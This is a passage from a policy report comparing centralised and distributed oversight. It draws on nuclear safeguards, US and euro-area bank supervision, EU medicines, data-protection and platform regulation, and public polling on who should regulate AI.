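Regional inspection has not removed every conflict with the IAEA. In 2004 Brazil refused to let the agency see the centrifuges at its enrichment plant in Resende, saying it had to protect its technology. After months of talks, the machines stayed behind panels while inspectors checked the surrounding pipes and valves. Brazil and Argentina also declined for more than two decades to accept a 1997 protocol that gives the IAEA wider access, and cited ABACC as part of their reason. A regional body can therefore help a country resist central oversight as well as accept it.

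The IAEA's worst failure came from its limited access, not from its work with regional partners. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a large secret weapons programme while the IAEA inspected the sites Iraq had declared. The agency had little practical means of looking elsewhere, and the 1997 protocol widened its access in response. A second inspectorate with the same limits would have missed the programme too.

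Euratom, the regional body, has more power over companies than the IAEA does, because the European Commission can punish them directly. In 1990 it put a German fuel manufacturer's plant under outside administration for four months for breaking the rules. The IAEA deals with governments and depends on the Security Council to compel them. Neither body can do much about a breach by a state if a permanent member of the council protects that state.

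### National regulators and peer review

Governments have given international bodies much less authority over accidents. Each country still licenses its own reactors and decides when they must shut, even though neglecting safety can also harm its neighbours. The explosion at Chernobyl in 1986, for example, spread radioactive fallout across Europe. Such spillovers seem to be a reason to give a central body authority over safety.

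Instead, they accept peer review, in which regulators or operators from other countries examine their work. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, requires members to keep regulation separate from promotion. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, an American think tank, links this requirement to the 1974 split. Every three years each member submits a report on its reactors and answers questions from the others. The convention contains no penalties. The IAEA also sends teams of foreign experts to examine a regulator or a plant, but only at the country's invitation.

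Japan invited such a team in 2007. The team judged the safety agency to be effectively independent of the part of the industry ministry that promoted nuclear power, but suggested that the law could make this clearer. It also asked Japan to clarify how the agency and the Cabinet Office commission divided their work. The parliamentary inquiry into Fukushima later judged the same regulators far more harshly. The team had read the laws and briefly interviewed officials, and Japan did not have to act on its advice.

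Peer reviewers also have a reason to be gentle, because the country they criticise this year may send a reviewer to theirs next year. American reviews of state programmes rely on peers too, but a central body can act on the findings and, at least in principle, take away a state's authority, a power no one has at the international level.

Reviews among companies can have stronger incentives. After Three Mile Island, American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects their plants and rates them confidentially. The ratings affect insurance costs, and one operator's accident could turn the public against all of them. American reactors produced less than 60 per cent of their potential output in 1980, but have produced about 90 per cent since the early 2000s. INPO probably contributed, though new NRC rules and competition in electricity markets also pushed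 operators to improve. INPO can only influence companies that join, and some new reactor startups have refused to, according to a participant in the discussion that Bowen and Ponangi summarise.

After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed amending the convention to make countries bring older reactors closer to modern standards. The United States and Russia were among those that opposed a binding change, and in 2015 members adopted a declaration with similar aims but no legal force. The European Union had gone further the year before by requiring its members to organise a joint review of a chosen safety topic at least every six years and publish the results. The European Commission can take a government to court for failing in these duties, but it cannot order a reactor to close.

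## Do several regulators in one market become lenient, and does a central body cure it?

A bank can change its regulator by applying for a different licence, and an internet company can choose which country to use as its European base, whereas a nuclear reactor cannot move to a country with a friendlier regulator. Regulators of banks and internet companies may therefore gain from being lenient, and there is some evidence from both industries on whether they are.

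### Why regulators might compete to be lenient

A firm that can switch regulators has influence over its current one. A strict regulator that drives a bank to a lenient one prevents no harm, because the bank carries on as before, so even a conscientious official may accept weaker standards. The temptation is greater if the regulator is funded by fees from the firms it oversees, since losing a large firm could mean cutting staff. Officials may also want to keep the prestige of overseeing famous companies.

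A regulator that no firm can leave may still be too lenient if most of the harm falls outside its territory. Suppose a bank does equal amounts of business in ten provinces, and a stricter rule would prevent total losses of 50 but cost the bank's home province 20 in jobs and taxes. The country would gain 30 overall, but the home province would avoid losses of only 5, so its regulator would probably reject the rule.

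Competition between regulators also has defenders. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) summarises a long argument about American banking. Supporters of the divided system say that state supervisors know local banks better, and that banks able to choose their regulator can escape an overbearing one. Critics expect a "race to the bottom", in which regulators compete by becoming more lenient.

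Counting bank failures cannot settle whether having several regulators leads to leniency, because banks choose their regulators. If more banks fail under a lenient regulator, the regulator may have been careless, or reckless banks may have chosen it because it was lenient.

### The same banks under different examiners

An American bank needs a charter, or licence, from either the federal government or a state. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) charters and supervises national banks. A state-chartered bank has two supervisors, its state's banking department and a federal agency. The federal agency is the Federal Reserve if the bank has joined the Federal Reserve System, and otherwise the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which repays depositors when a bank fails.

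In 1994 Congress passed a law to reduce paperwork by letting state and federal examiners alternate. They now take turns at most healthy state-chartered banks, with an exam every 12 months, or every 18 for small banks. The rules fix the interval in advance, so a bank cannot choose who comes next, and federal examiners are no more likely than state examiners to arrive when the bank is in trouble.

Agarwal and colleagues used this rotation to compare each bank with itself between 1996 and 2010. Every examination ends with a CAMELS rating from 1 (best) to 5, which covers capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A worse rating can raise the price of deposit insurance and block a merger. The table shows which examiners were responsible when a rating changed.

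| Change in rating | Federal examiners | State examiners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All downgrades | 62% | 38% |
| Downgrades to 3 or worse | 69% | 31% |
| Upgrades | 45% | 55% |

Federal examiners were tougher than state examiners on all six components of the rating, and most of all on management, which leaves the most room for judgement. The average rating got worse after a federal visit and partly recovered after a state one. Moving from a state to a federal examiner worsened it by about a third of the standard deviation of a single bank's rating over the period.

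Banks also held more capital, reported more bad loans and made lower profits during federal turns, but their lending did not slow. Some began adjusting their accounts in the six months before federal examiners were due. If they were preparing for the tougher examiner, the ratings understate the real difference in strictness.

Later events suggest that the state examiners were too lenient, rather than the federal ones too harsh, which the evidence above could not show by itself. A bank was 40 per cent more likely to become a "problem bank", meaning one rated 4 or 5, if the past gap between its federal and state ratings was one standard deviation larger. This held when the researchers allowed for the bank's earlier ratings and for how often its examiners disagreed in either direction. States with more lenient examiners also had more bank failures, and their banks had repaid less of the government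 bailout money from the 2008 crisis.

The researchers accept that these patterns do not prove that leniency caused the failures. If a bank was good at hiding its problems, its examiners might disagree about it, and it might also fail later. They also note that the best number of problem banks is probably above zero, because an economy needs some risky lending.

They considered two more benign explanations of the rotation. State examiners might do a quick check between thorough federal ones, or bankers might confide in a friendly state examiner because they fear the federal one. But a quick check would not be expected to reverse a thorough one, as state examiners in effect did when they upgraded banks. The gap between state and federal ratings was also widest when the local economy was weak, which is when careful supervision matters most.

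The 1994 change provides a second test. Before the rotation began, both supervisors oversaw state-chartered banks in every cycle. Agarwal and colleagues compared these banks with similar national banks and thrifts (savings banks that specialise in home loans), whose supervision had not changed. After the rotation began, the state-chartered banks received better ratings, held slightly less capital and reported fewer bad loans. This comparison bears more directly on the question of one regulator or several, because a strict federal supervisor now had to share control with a more lenient one. It assumes that the stricter supervisor had prevailed when both examined a bank at once, which is plausible but hard to check.

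### Why were state examiners more lenient?

Concern for the local economy had the largest effect. When a state's unemployment was one standard deviation higher, the gap between its examiners and the federal ones was about 50 per cent wider. Falling house prices also widened the gap. This resembles the example of the ten provinces. State officials see jobs disappear when a local bank closes, but if the bank stays open too long and fails, much of the cost falls on an insurance fund paid for by banks across the country.

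States that spent more of their budget on training, or had more experienced examiners, were also closer to the federal standard. The number of examiners per bank made no clear difference.

Agarwal and colleagues found no support for corruption as an explanation for leniency. Neither convictions of officials for corruption nor a ranking of state integrity laws predicted it. States where many examiners moved to jobs in finance were less lenient, perhaps because their examiners were better. If examiners were going easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them, those states should have been the most lenient. The abstract of an earlier draft, by Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012), had listed regulatory capture among the explanations, so the conclusion changed.

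The evidence on whether fees make state examiners lenient is harder to interpret. State banking departments charge for supervision, and larger banks pay more, while the Federal Reserve and the FDIC do not charge these banks for examinations. State examiners were especially lenient towards larger banks, which could be because they wanted to keep the fees. But it might also be because large banks employ more local people and are harder to understand. New banks were more common in lenient states, which suggests that leniency attracts business even if officials do not intend it to.

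### Countrywide changes its regulator

In November 2006 Countrywide, a very large mortgage lender, announced that it would give up its national bank charter and become a thrift. It would leave the OCC and the Federal Reserve for the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), a federal agency. According to American Banker's *Countrywide to Drop Bank Charter in Favor of OTS* (2006), the company said it wanted one regulator instead of two, and one that focused on housing. Outsiders offered another reason, which was that bankers expected the OTS to be less strict in applying new federal guidelines on riskier mortgages.

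The official inquiry into the financial crisis supported the outsiders, according to Agarwal and colleagues. It found that the OCC had been looking harder at how Countrywide valued property, and that the Federal Reserve disliked the company's "option" mortgages, which let borrowers pay so little each month that their debt could grow. The OTS approved the change of regulator in March 2007. According to HousingWire, the change benefited Countrywide when it eased the terms of a loan. Its old regulators would have made it record a loss at once, but the OTS would not if it believed the property still covered the debt.

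The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) had reasons to want to supervise Countrywide. It relied on fees from the firms it supervised and competed with other agencies for the largest of them, as *Regulator failed to rein in banks' risky practices* (2008) explained. In the agency's *2007 Annual Report*, OTS director John Reich described promoting the thrift charter to financial executives and setting up an information booth at industry conferences.

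This is a clear case of forum shopping, but it does not show that the OTS ruined Countrywide. The company had made many of its bad loans under its earlier regulators, and the market for its riskiest mortgages collapsed within months of the switch. Countrywide had to sell itself to avoid failure. Other banks moved the opposite way. In 2006 Citigroup decided to move $174 billion of assets out of two thrifts and into its national bank, and Capital One also chose a national charter. When firms choose a charter, they weigh convenience and the powers it gives them as well as how strict the regulator is.

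Washington Mutual is better evidence about the OTS, which had supervised it for years. The bank's fees paid for 12 to 15 per cent of the agency's budget, according to *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (Levin, 2010). In an email Reich called the bank's chief executive "my largest constituent". OTS examiners criticised the bank's lending every year from 2004, and every year the bank promised to improve. The OTS took no enforcement action until 2008, the year the bank failed.

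The OTS also obstructed the FDIC, which would have to pay depositors if the bank failed. It refused to let the FDIC take part in an examination, denied the FDIC's examiner access to data and for several months would not give him a desk at the bank. The FDIC spent more than a month trying to persuade the OTS to lower the bank's rating to 4, then lowered the rating alone on 18 September 2008. A week later the OTS closed the bank, which had $300 billion in assets, when the FDIC's insurance fund held about $45 billion.

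Levin was a politician assigning blame, but he relied on the agency's own emails and examination reports. Those records also suggest a cause that has little to do with competition between regulators. One examiner wrote that it was hard to do more than nag the bank while it was not losing money. A regulator without rivals could think the same, and banks under other agencies, including Citigroup, also needed rescue in 2008.

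The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 abolished the OTS and moved most of its work to the OCC in July 2011. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* noted that a revised agreement between the agencies gave the FDIC more authority to examine banks it insures. The act also restricted charter changes by troubled banks, which addresses forum shopping more directly than merging regulators does.

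Abolishing the OTS removed one competitor but not the incentive to be lenient. The OCC also relies on fees from the banks it supervises, and the Center for Responsible Lending's *Neglect and Inaction* accused both agencies of treating banks as customers. The OCC still shares the market with the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the states. Agarwal and colleagues mention reports that many small banks switched to state charters after the OTS merged into the OCC.

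### The European Central Bank takes over the largest banks

The euro area went further by putting a single body in charge of its largest banks. Governments agreed to this in 2012, after national supervisors had been slow to act against failing banks during the debt crisis. The European Central Bank took over supervision of about 130 banks in November 2014. The main test for inclusion is whether a bank's assets exceed €30 billion or equal at least a fifth of its country's GDP. National authorities still supervise the smaller banks.

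Before the change, the ECB and national supervisors re-examined the banks' assets using a common method. They found that the banks had overvalued them by about €48 billion, and that 25 banks were short of capital at the end of 2013. National supervisors had accepted many of those values, but they also helped find the errors, so the common method and scrutiny from other countries may have mattered as much as a new central decision-maker.

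*Supranational Supervision* (Haselmann, Singla and Vig, 2022) examined what happened next, mainly in Germany. It compared banks that lent to the same company, where one had moved to ECB supervision and another had stayed with the national supervisor. A change in the company's prospects should have affected both banks' assessments of it, so a difference between those assessments is evidence of a difference in supervision.

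They looked at risk weights, which determine how much capital a bank needs to cover possible losses. A €100 million loan with a risk weight of 50 per cent counts as €50 million when supervisors check whether the bank has enough capital. Large banks calculate these weights with their own models, and supervisors decide whether to accept them. Both groups of banks faced the same rules, so the supervisors differed only in how they used their discretion.

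After the ECB took over supervision of some banks, their risk weights rose by about 7 percentage points relative to those of other banks lending to the same companies. If a bank must hold capital equal to 10.5 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, this means about €735,000 more capital for a €100 million loan. These banks also raised their estimates of companies' chances of default by 4.1 per cent relative to the other banks.

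The extra strictness appears to have corrected a bias. Under national supervision, the larger banks had reported risk weights 8.2 percentage points lower than smaller banks for the same borrowers, even though their loss rates on those loans were 0.6 percentage points higher. The ECB removed the difference in risk weights. Banks also reported higher risk weights when fewer members of their supervisory team came from the bank's own country, which suggests that supervisors from other countries were stricter.

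State examiners in the United States were most lenient when the local economy was weak. In Germany, Haselmann and colleagues found that supervisors favoured large banks, but found no sign that they favoured banks with heavy losses. This is consistent with large banks having more influence, though supervisors might also have trusted large banks' models more because those banks employed more specialists.

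When only the largest banks moved to ECB supervision, risk shifted to the smaller banks that stayed under national supervisors. Banks under the ECB cut their lending to the same companies by about 10 per cent more than banks under national supervisors did, with larger cuts for risky borrowers. They also sold risky corporate bonds, almost all of which ended up with the smaller banks. This shift could be an improvement, because authorities can close a small bank more easily than a large one. But small banks tend to have simpler ways of managing risk, and the researchers do not claim to know which effect is greater. Companies that had borrowed mainly from the large banks saw their sales, investment and employment fall.

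Governments often end up paying for bank failures. Cuadros-Solas, Salvador and Suárez (2023) found that government credit ratings implied less risk after the largest banks moved to central supervision. Europe's recovery from its debt crisis and the ECB's purchases of government bonds may also have improved the ratings, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison of loans to the same company.

Even under central supervision, national governments can still make some of the decisions about failing banks. In June 2017 the ECB declared two banks in Italy's Veneto region to be failing. The EU body responsible for winding up large banks decided that their failure did not threaten the wider public, which left the matter to Italian law. The Italian government then chose who would bear the losses and committed taxpayers' money, with about €5 billion in cash and up to €12 billion in guarantees.

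### Three European designs

European law on medicines, personal data and large online platforms also mixes central and national authority. The arrangements differ in how much choice a firm has over its regulator and in who can overrule the regulator leading its case.

| System | Who leads a case | Can the firm choose? | Who settles disagreements? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicines, central route | National experts appointed by a joint committee | No | The joint committee advises and the European Commission decides |
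| Medicines, mutual recognition | A country that has already approved the medicine | Yes | National agencies or, if they fail, the Commission |
| Personal data | The authority where the firm has its main EU office | Only by moving that office | A board of national authorities |
| Very large platforms | The Commission, for their special duties | No | The Commission, subject to the courts |

Since 1995 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) has run the central route, which is compulsory for many new products, including cancer drugs and medicines made with biotechnology. A company submits one application, and a committee with a member from each country appoints two of its members to lead separate assessments with staff from their national agencies. The committee has 210 days to give an opinion, not counting pauses while the company answers questions. The European Commission then decides for the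 whole EU.

Under mutual recognition, a company gets approval in one country and then asks others to accept it. Another country can object only if it sees a potentially serious risk to public health. The national agencies then have 60 days to agree. If they cannot, the EMA's committee gives an opinion and the Commission makes a binding decision. A similar procedure in the 1980s ended only in opinions that countries could ignore, and they objected to almost every application.

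National agencies receive fees for leading assessments, and under mutual recognition the company chooses the agency. An agency that wants the work therefore has some reason to be quick and agreeable, as the OTS did. But the medicine will also be sold in the other countries, so they have reason to check the assessment and the power to force a review. Washington Mutual's other regulator, the FDIC, could do much less in 2007 because it could not see the loan files.

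### Data protection and the home-country problem

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. It lets a company that operates across the EU deal mainly with a single lead authority, the one in the country where it has its main European office. This is Ireland's Data Protection Commission for Google, Apple, Meta and TikTok, and Luxembourg's authority for Amazon.

The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the lead rejects their objections, the European Data Protection Board, where every national authority has a seat, settles the dispute by a two-thirds majority, or by a simple majority if that fails. The lead must then issue a decision that follows the board's ruling.

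The largest cases have been slow and contentious.

- Ireland began investigating how WhatsApp, which belongs to Meta, explained its use of data in December 2018. Two years later it proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million. Eight authorities objected, the board told Ireland to reassess the fine, and in September 2021 it came to €225 million.
- Campaigners complained about the legal basis for advertising on Facebook and Instagram on the day the GDPR took effect. Ireland accepted much of Meta's argument, but the board did not. The fines, €390 million in total, came in January 2023, more than four and a half years after the complaints.
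- Ireland proposed to stop Meta sending Europeans' Facebook data to the United States, but without a fine. The board insisted on one, and in May 2023 Ireland fined Meta €1.2 billion.

The advertising dispute continued after the fines. The board had also told Ireland to investigate Meta's use of data further. Ireland asked a court to annul that instruction, arguing that the board had no power to give it, and lost in January 2025. Meanwhile, in July 2023, Norway, which also applies the GDPR, used an emergency power to ban Meta's targeted advertising in its territory for three months. That October, the board extended the ban to all countries that apply the GDPR.

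These cases fit the theory of leniency, but the theory is not the only explanation. The Irish state funds Ireland's authority, so the authority does not depend on fees from the companies. Ireland does depend on technology companies for jobs and tax revenue, and people in the 26 other EU countries bear most of the harm when the companies misuse data. But the authority also had to enforce a new law, untested in court, against some of the world's richest companies and their expensive lawyers. It had to defend the final decisions when the companies appealed in Irish courts, while the other authorities that objected to its drafts did not.

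The companies mostly chose Ireland before the GDPR existed, for its taxes and English-speaking workers, so their presence there is weak evidence of shopping for a lenient data regulator. The law still gives companies a reason to care where their main EU office is, because that country's regulator takes the lead in supervising them. In March 2023, when OpenAI had no main office in the EU, Italy's regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about four weeks. In February 2024, OpenAI made its Irish company responsible for its European service, and Ireland's regulator became its lead authority.

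Regulators seem to have disagreed less in some later cases. In 2025 Ireland fined TikTok €530 million over data transfers to China, and no other authority objected to the draft decision. Either Ireland had become stricter or the authorities had learned what to expect from one another. Review could produce both effects.

The EU adopted a reform of the procedure in November 2025, and it will apply from April 2027. The lead authority will have 15 months to send its draft decision to the others, with up to 12 more for complicated cases. Simple cases will have a 12-month procedure. The lead must also share a summary of the main issues early, so that the others can disagree before it has spent years on an investigation. The reform also sets common rules on which complaints authorities must accept and when companies and complainants can comment.

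A 27-month limit would have shortened the Facebook advertising case, in which Ireland took more than three years to produce a draft. But a deadline cannot make a reluctant authority ask difficult questions, and the home country's authority still leads the investigation. Early disclosure may help more, because it lets other authorities challenge the scope of an investigation while there is time to widen it.

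### The Commission supervises the largest platforms

European governments had seen these delays when they negotiated the Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on illegal content and other online risks. The Commission first proposed that a platform's home country should lead, with the Commission able to step in. France and others successfully pushed to put the Commission in charge of the largest platforms. For platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, only the Commission enforces the special duties to assess and reduce the risks they create. National regulators supervise smaller platforms and share responsibility with the Commission for the large platforms' ordinary duties. The EU's AI Act later gave the Commission a similar role over general-purpose AI models.

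The Commission has sometimes acted quickly. In April 2024 it opened a case about TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded users for watching videos, and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok withdrew them within days. The case ended in August, after 105 days, when TikTok made a binding promise not to bring them back.

Harder cases have taken much longer. The Commission opened its first formal case against X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later. The decision covered misleading verification badges, an inadequate register of advertisements and researchers' access to data. It left open the harder questions about illegal content and manipulation. Ireland's case against WhatsApp took longer, but the laws and the cases differ, so the comparison shows only that a central body can also be slow.

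The European Commission charges large platforms a fee for supervising them, and the European Central Bank charges banks. These fees give the regulators little reason to please a company that cannot change regulators by moving its office within their territory. The US Office of Thrift Supervision also relied on fees, but thrifts could switch to another regulator and pay their fees there, which gave the office a reason to be lenient.

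Central enforcement has a different weakness here, because the Commission is a political body that also negotiates trade agreements, whereas the GDPR requires national data authorities to be independent. After the fine on X, the American government barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the law behind it, and four European campaigners from the country. A government that wants lenient treatment for its companies can threaten the Commission over trade, and the Commission has to weigh its whole relationship with that government. Ireland would face the same kind of pressure, probably with less power to resist it, but an independent European agency would separate enforcement from trade policy more clearly.

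National regulators remain necessary because they receive users' complaints and understand local languages and politics. In May 2025 the Commission took five countries to court for failing to appoint a regulator under the act or give it proper powers. A central body can replace a weak national regulator for large platforms, but people who complain about smaller ones still depend on the regulator in the country where the company is based.

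### Bottlenecks and local knowledge

The two usual complaints about central bodies, that they are slow and know too little, both have some support.

Haselmann and colleagues found that ECB supervision came with a loss of information. For less risky loans, the large banks' models became worse at distinguishing borrowers who would default from those who would not, while the models of banks under national supervisors improved. The large banks' estimates of default also became more alike, with a standard deviation 6 per cent lower than at other banks. A distant supervisor may find it easier to demand caution from everybody than to judge which loans deserve it. But the national supervisors, despite their better information, had accepted risk weights that were too low for the largest banks.

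The EMA keeps much of its expertise in national agencies, and Britain's departure from the EU tested that arrangement. The British agency had led assessments for more than 370 centrally approved medicines, and other national agencies took over that work. The EMA also had to move its headquarters from London to Amsterdam. These changes would have been harder for an institution with all its specialists in one office.

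Central approval was slower than national approval for the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine. Britain authorised it on 2 December 2020, under an emergency exception in EU law that every member state could have used. Nearly all of them waited for the EMA, and the Commission approved the vaccine on 21 December. The 19-day delay came at a terrible point in the pandemic, though the EU's approval imposed stricter conditions on the manufacturer than Britain's emergency authorisation.

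Central approval also failed to make governments use a vaccine in the same way. In March 2021, after reports of rare blood clots, more than a dozen European countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine, although the EMA still said that its benefits outweighed its risks. The EMA repeated this on 18 March after a review, and most of the countries resumed using the vaccine. They then set different age limits, and Denmark stopped using it altogether. EU law lets each government decide how to use a vaccine, but people in neighbouring countries heard conflicting advice about the same evidence.

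Bottlenecks can also form in distributed systems. Dozens of authorities enforce the GDPR, but Ireland's handles most of the largest technology companies, and the others usually have to wait for its draft decisions. A central agency would at least have a budget and staff that matched the work. Every country would also have a say in running it, whereas only Irish voters choose the legislators who fund Ireland's authority.

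A central body also does not end competition with regulators outside its jurisdiction. In 2018 Nordea, the largest Nordic bank, moved its head office from Sweden to Finland and came under the ECB's supervision. It expected to save at least €1 billion, mainly in contributions to deposit insurance and to funds for dealing with failing banks. The ECB had a reputation for strictness, so cost can matter more to a firm than lenient treatment.

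Agarwal and colleagues suggested a compromise for Europe in which local supervisors would keep much of the daily work, but "tripwires" would let more distant supervisors step in, especially in bad times and at large banks. For example, the central supervisor could take over when a bank's capital fell below a set level. Such a rule would keep local knowledge and limit a local supervisor's power to delay. The central body would also need its own access to the bank's records, because a lenient supervisor can accept accounts that show a failing bank above that level. The FDIC had staff ready to examine Washington Mutual's loans, but could not do so without the OTS's cooperation.

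## Do people trust a central body more than several smaller ones?

The comparisons of bank supervisors and data regulators cover what overseers did, not whether the public accepted their authority. Many surveys measure public acceptance, but hardly any compare one body with several. Researchers have tested how people react when authority moves from national governments to an international body, and pollsters have asked whether the federal government or the states should regulate AI. Both concern the level of government that decides. A country can have one national regulator or ten, so a preference for the national level doesn't show how many bodies people want.

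### Giving an international body more power

The closest thing to a direct test is a climate policy experiment in *Towards a More Nuanced Understanding* (Anderson, Bernauer and Kachi, 2017). In February 2016, the polling company YouGov surveyed 1,600 people in Germany and 1,600 in the United States. Each person read about a "Global Climate Conference" at which 190 countries negotiate emissions cuts, under rules that varied at random. Countries decided either by consensus or by majority vote, and an agreement took effect either automatically or only after the national legislature approved it. A country keeps the most control under consensus with legislative approval, which is roughly how the real climate talks work, and the least under majority voting with automatic effect.

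Participants then rated their agreement with statements such as "I think the Global Climate Conference serves an important role in society". Another statement, that the conference should keep making decisions, measured willingness to defer to it.

In the United States, people were between 5 percentage points less likely and 13 points more likely to agree with the first statement when the conference had the most power than when it had the least. In Germany, they were between 15 points less likely and 3 points more likely to agree. These are 95 per cent confidence intervals, and because both include zero, Anderson and colleagues could not conclude that the extra power had any effect.

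The German result doesn't rule out a fall of 15 points, which would matter a great deal to a new institution. An experiment with this much uncertainty would detect a true difference of 5 points only about one time in five. The result makes a collapse in perceived legitimacy very unlikely, but it is compatible with a moderate loss.

Confusion about the rules does not seem to explain the result. Participants in both countries said that automatic agreements left their country with less control, though only Americans thought the same of majority voting. About 21 per cent of Americans and 15 per cent of Germans got at least one question about the rules wrong twice, but excluding these participants did not change the main finding.

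One result hinted at an effect in the other direction. Americans who were extremely interested in international politics were more willing to let the conference keep making decisions when it had more power. The estimated increase ranged from 13 to 70 points, so the group was probably very small. Their responses to the statement about the conference's role in society did not clearly change, and no similar effect appeared in Germany.

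All four versions of the conference were a single body, so the experiment addresses how much authority a central body has, not whether to have one. The conference was also imaginary, and no politician had campaigned against it. Anderson and colleagues accept that hostile politicians or newspapers could make the same transfer of power a reason for distrust.

Giving an international organisation more authority may also polarise opinion without changing the average much. *Cosmopolitan Identity, Authority, and Domestic Support of International Organizations* (2024) reports an experiment in six countries in which reactions to an organisation's authority depended on whether people had a cosmopolitan identity, meaning an attachment to the world as a whole. Anderson and colleagues had looked for a split between left and right and found none, but ideology is different from identity, and their groups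 were small for detecting any split.

People may also care more about who controls a central body than about how powerful it is. *Public Opinion on Institutional Designs for the United Nations* (2022) reports a conjoint experiment in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States. Respondents judged imaginary designs for the UN in which nine features varied at random, so that researchers could estimate the effect of each feature separately. Many people wanted the UN to keep or increase its authority over member states, and wanted bodies that represent citizens more directly to control its decisions. But preferences varied with whether a reform would give the respondent's own country more influence or less, so a design that is popular in India may be unpopular in the United States.

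### Level, procedure, results and expertise

If the amount of authority matters so little on average, something else must explain the large differences in how people see these institutions. In the climate experiment, people who thought the conference democratic and effective also thought it more legitimate. This fits the distinction between throughput and output legitimacy, but it is only a correlation. Someone who already likes the conference may call it democratic for that reason, and people who worried about climate change rated it more legitimate whatever its rules.

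Of the participants who considered the conference democratic, 65 per cent gave as a reason that its voting rule was democratic, although they had not all read about the same rule. Those who considered it undemocratic most often complained that undemocratic countries took part, and next most often that business interests dominated the talks. Neither changing the voting rule nor dividing the conference into three would remove these objections.

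*Can institutional reforms improve the legitimacy of international organizations*, a Stockholm University study of real organisations, also concludes that the perceived legitimacy of the UN Security Council and the International Monetary Fund does not depend on one overriding quality. For the UN's climate body, people's existing beliefs probably matter more than any feature of the institution.

People's beliefs about an institution depend partly on their own circumstances. In *Citizens, Elites, and the Legitimacy of Global Governance*, Dellmuth, Scholte and colleagues (2022) used coordinated surveys of citizens and elites to study four individual characteristics: socioeconomic status, political values, the places people identify with and their view of institutions at home. If people judge a distant organisation partly by how much they trust their own government, a new international regulator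 will start with high trust in some countries and low trust in others, which is a difficulty for its designers.

In surveys that compare levels of government, trust does not consistently rise or fall with distance from the citizen either. In recent Eurobarometer surveys, which the European Commission runs, about half of respondents have said they tend to trust the EU, and only about a third their national government. Regional and local authorities have also scored higher than national governments. In many years of Gallup polls, Americans have trusted local government most, then state government, and Congress far less. The national level rates poorly in both places, but the levels do different jobs. A town council that collects rubbish has fewer chances to anger people than a parliament that raises taxes, so its higher rating is weak evidence that people would trust it to inspect a data centre.

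### Polls on who should regulate AI

The clearest question about levels of government is in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), a university poll of 1,330 Americans in February and March 2026. Asked whether "(the federal government) or (state governments) should take the lead on regulating artificial intelligence", 52 per cent of respondents chose the federal government. In the same poll, 65 per cent said that government had done too little to regulate AI, so some respondents may have chosen the level they thought more likely to act. Those who wanted the federal government to take the lead may also still want their state to have a role.

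Poll answers change considerably with the choices offered. In one Fox News poll, voters were asked to pick a single overseer for AI, while in another, reported by Balara (2026), they rated each body separately.

| Body | Chosen as the one overseer | Should have "a great deal" of responsibility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technology industry | 28% | 54% |
| Federal government | 35% (Congress 24%, president 11%) | 51% |
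| State governments | 26% | 39% |

The industry came first in the single-choice poll only because the federal government appeared as two options. When voters could rate each body separately, the shares giving a great deal of responsibility to each of the three added up to 144 per cent, so at least 22 per cent of voters must have given it to more than one body. The true share is probably higher. This is the closest these polls come to measuring support for distributed oversight. It suggests that many people do not see the choice as exclusive, though sharing work between a regulator and the firms it regulates is very different from sharing it between two regulators.

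The same problem affects comparisons of government with companies. According to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026), nearly seven in ten likely voters in Georgia wanted the US government to do more to regulate AI, rather than leave companies to regulate themselves. But in a national survey of 2,051 adults in September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that people wanted companies and the government to manage AI together. They may have wanted companies involved because they thought whoever builds a dangerous product should be answerable for it, not because they trusted the companies much.

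Organisations with a stake in the outcome commissioned several other polls, some during the dispute over whether federal law should displace state AI laws.

- TechNet, which lobbies for technology companies, surveyed 1,978 registered voters in November 2025. TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) reports that 75 per cent wanted "a single national AI development policy".
- In the same week, a group that campaigns against corporate power asked 2,257 likely voters whether they trusted or distrusted "the technology companies developing AI systems to adequately prioritize safety". Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025) records 12 per cent who trusted them and 70 per cent who did not.
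- In December 2025, a group critical of large technology companies asked 1,800 registered voters how much they trusted "the Trump Administration to regulate AI in a way that protects the public". In the Tech Oversight Project's *National Tracking Poll #2512120* (2026), 36 per cent had a great deal or a fair amount of trust, and 55 per cent had not a lot or none.

TechNet's 75 per cent is much higher than the university poll's 52 per cent, perhaps because of the wording. "A single national policy" sounds orderly, and it doesn't mention that states would lose a power. A single policy also does not require a single regulator. For example, American states issue most licences for radioactive materials, under largely national standards.

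The question about the Trump administration measures trust in the people currently in office. Some voters probably want the federal government to regulate AI but do not trust this president to do it, and others will feel the same about the next one. Respondents to any poll about a level of government may be thinking of whoever runs it at the time, so such polls call for caution.

Two polls from October 2026 suggest that people want some distance between regulators and politicians. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reported that 74 per cent of voters in a Harvard CAPS/Harris survey wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans most trusted independent experts outside both government and the industry. Navigator advises progressive campaigners on their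 messages, so its poll also has a sponsor with an interest in the results. The polls differ on whether the regulator should be part of government. Both show a wish for expertise and independence, which a country could meet with one independent body of experts or several.

American pollsters have mostly asked about the federal government, the states and the industry. The experiments on climate and the UN are better evidence than these polls of how people would view an international AI regulator, though they are still rather indirect.

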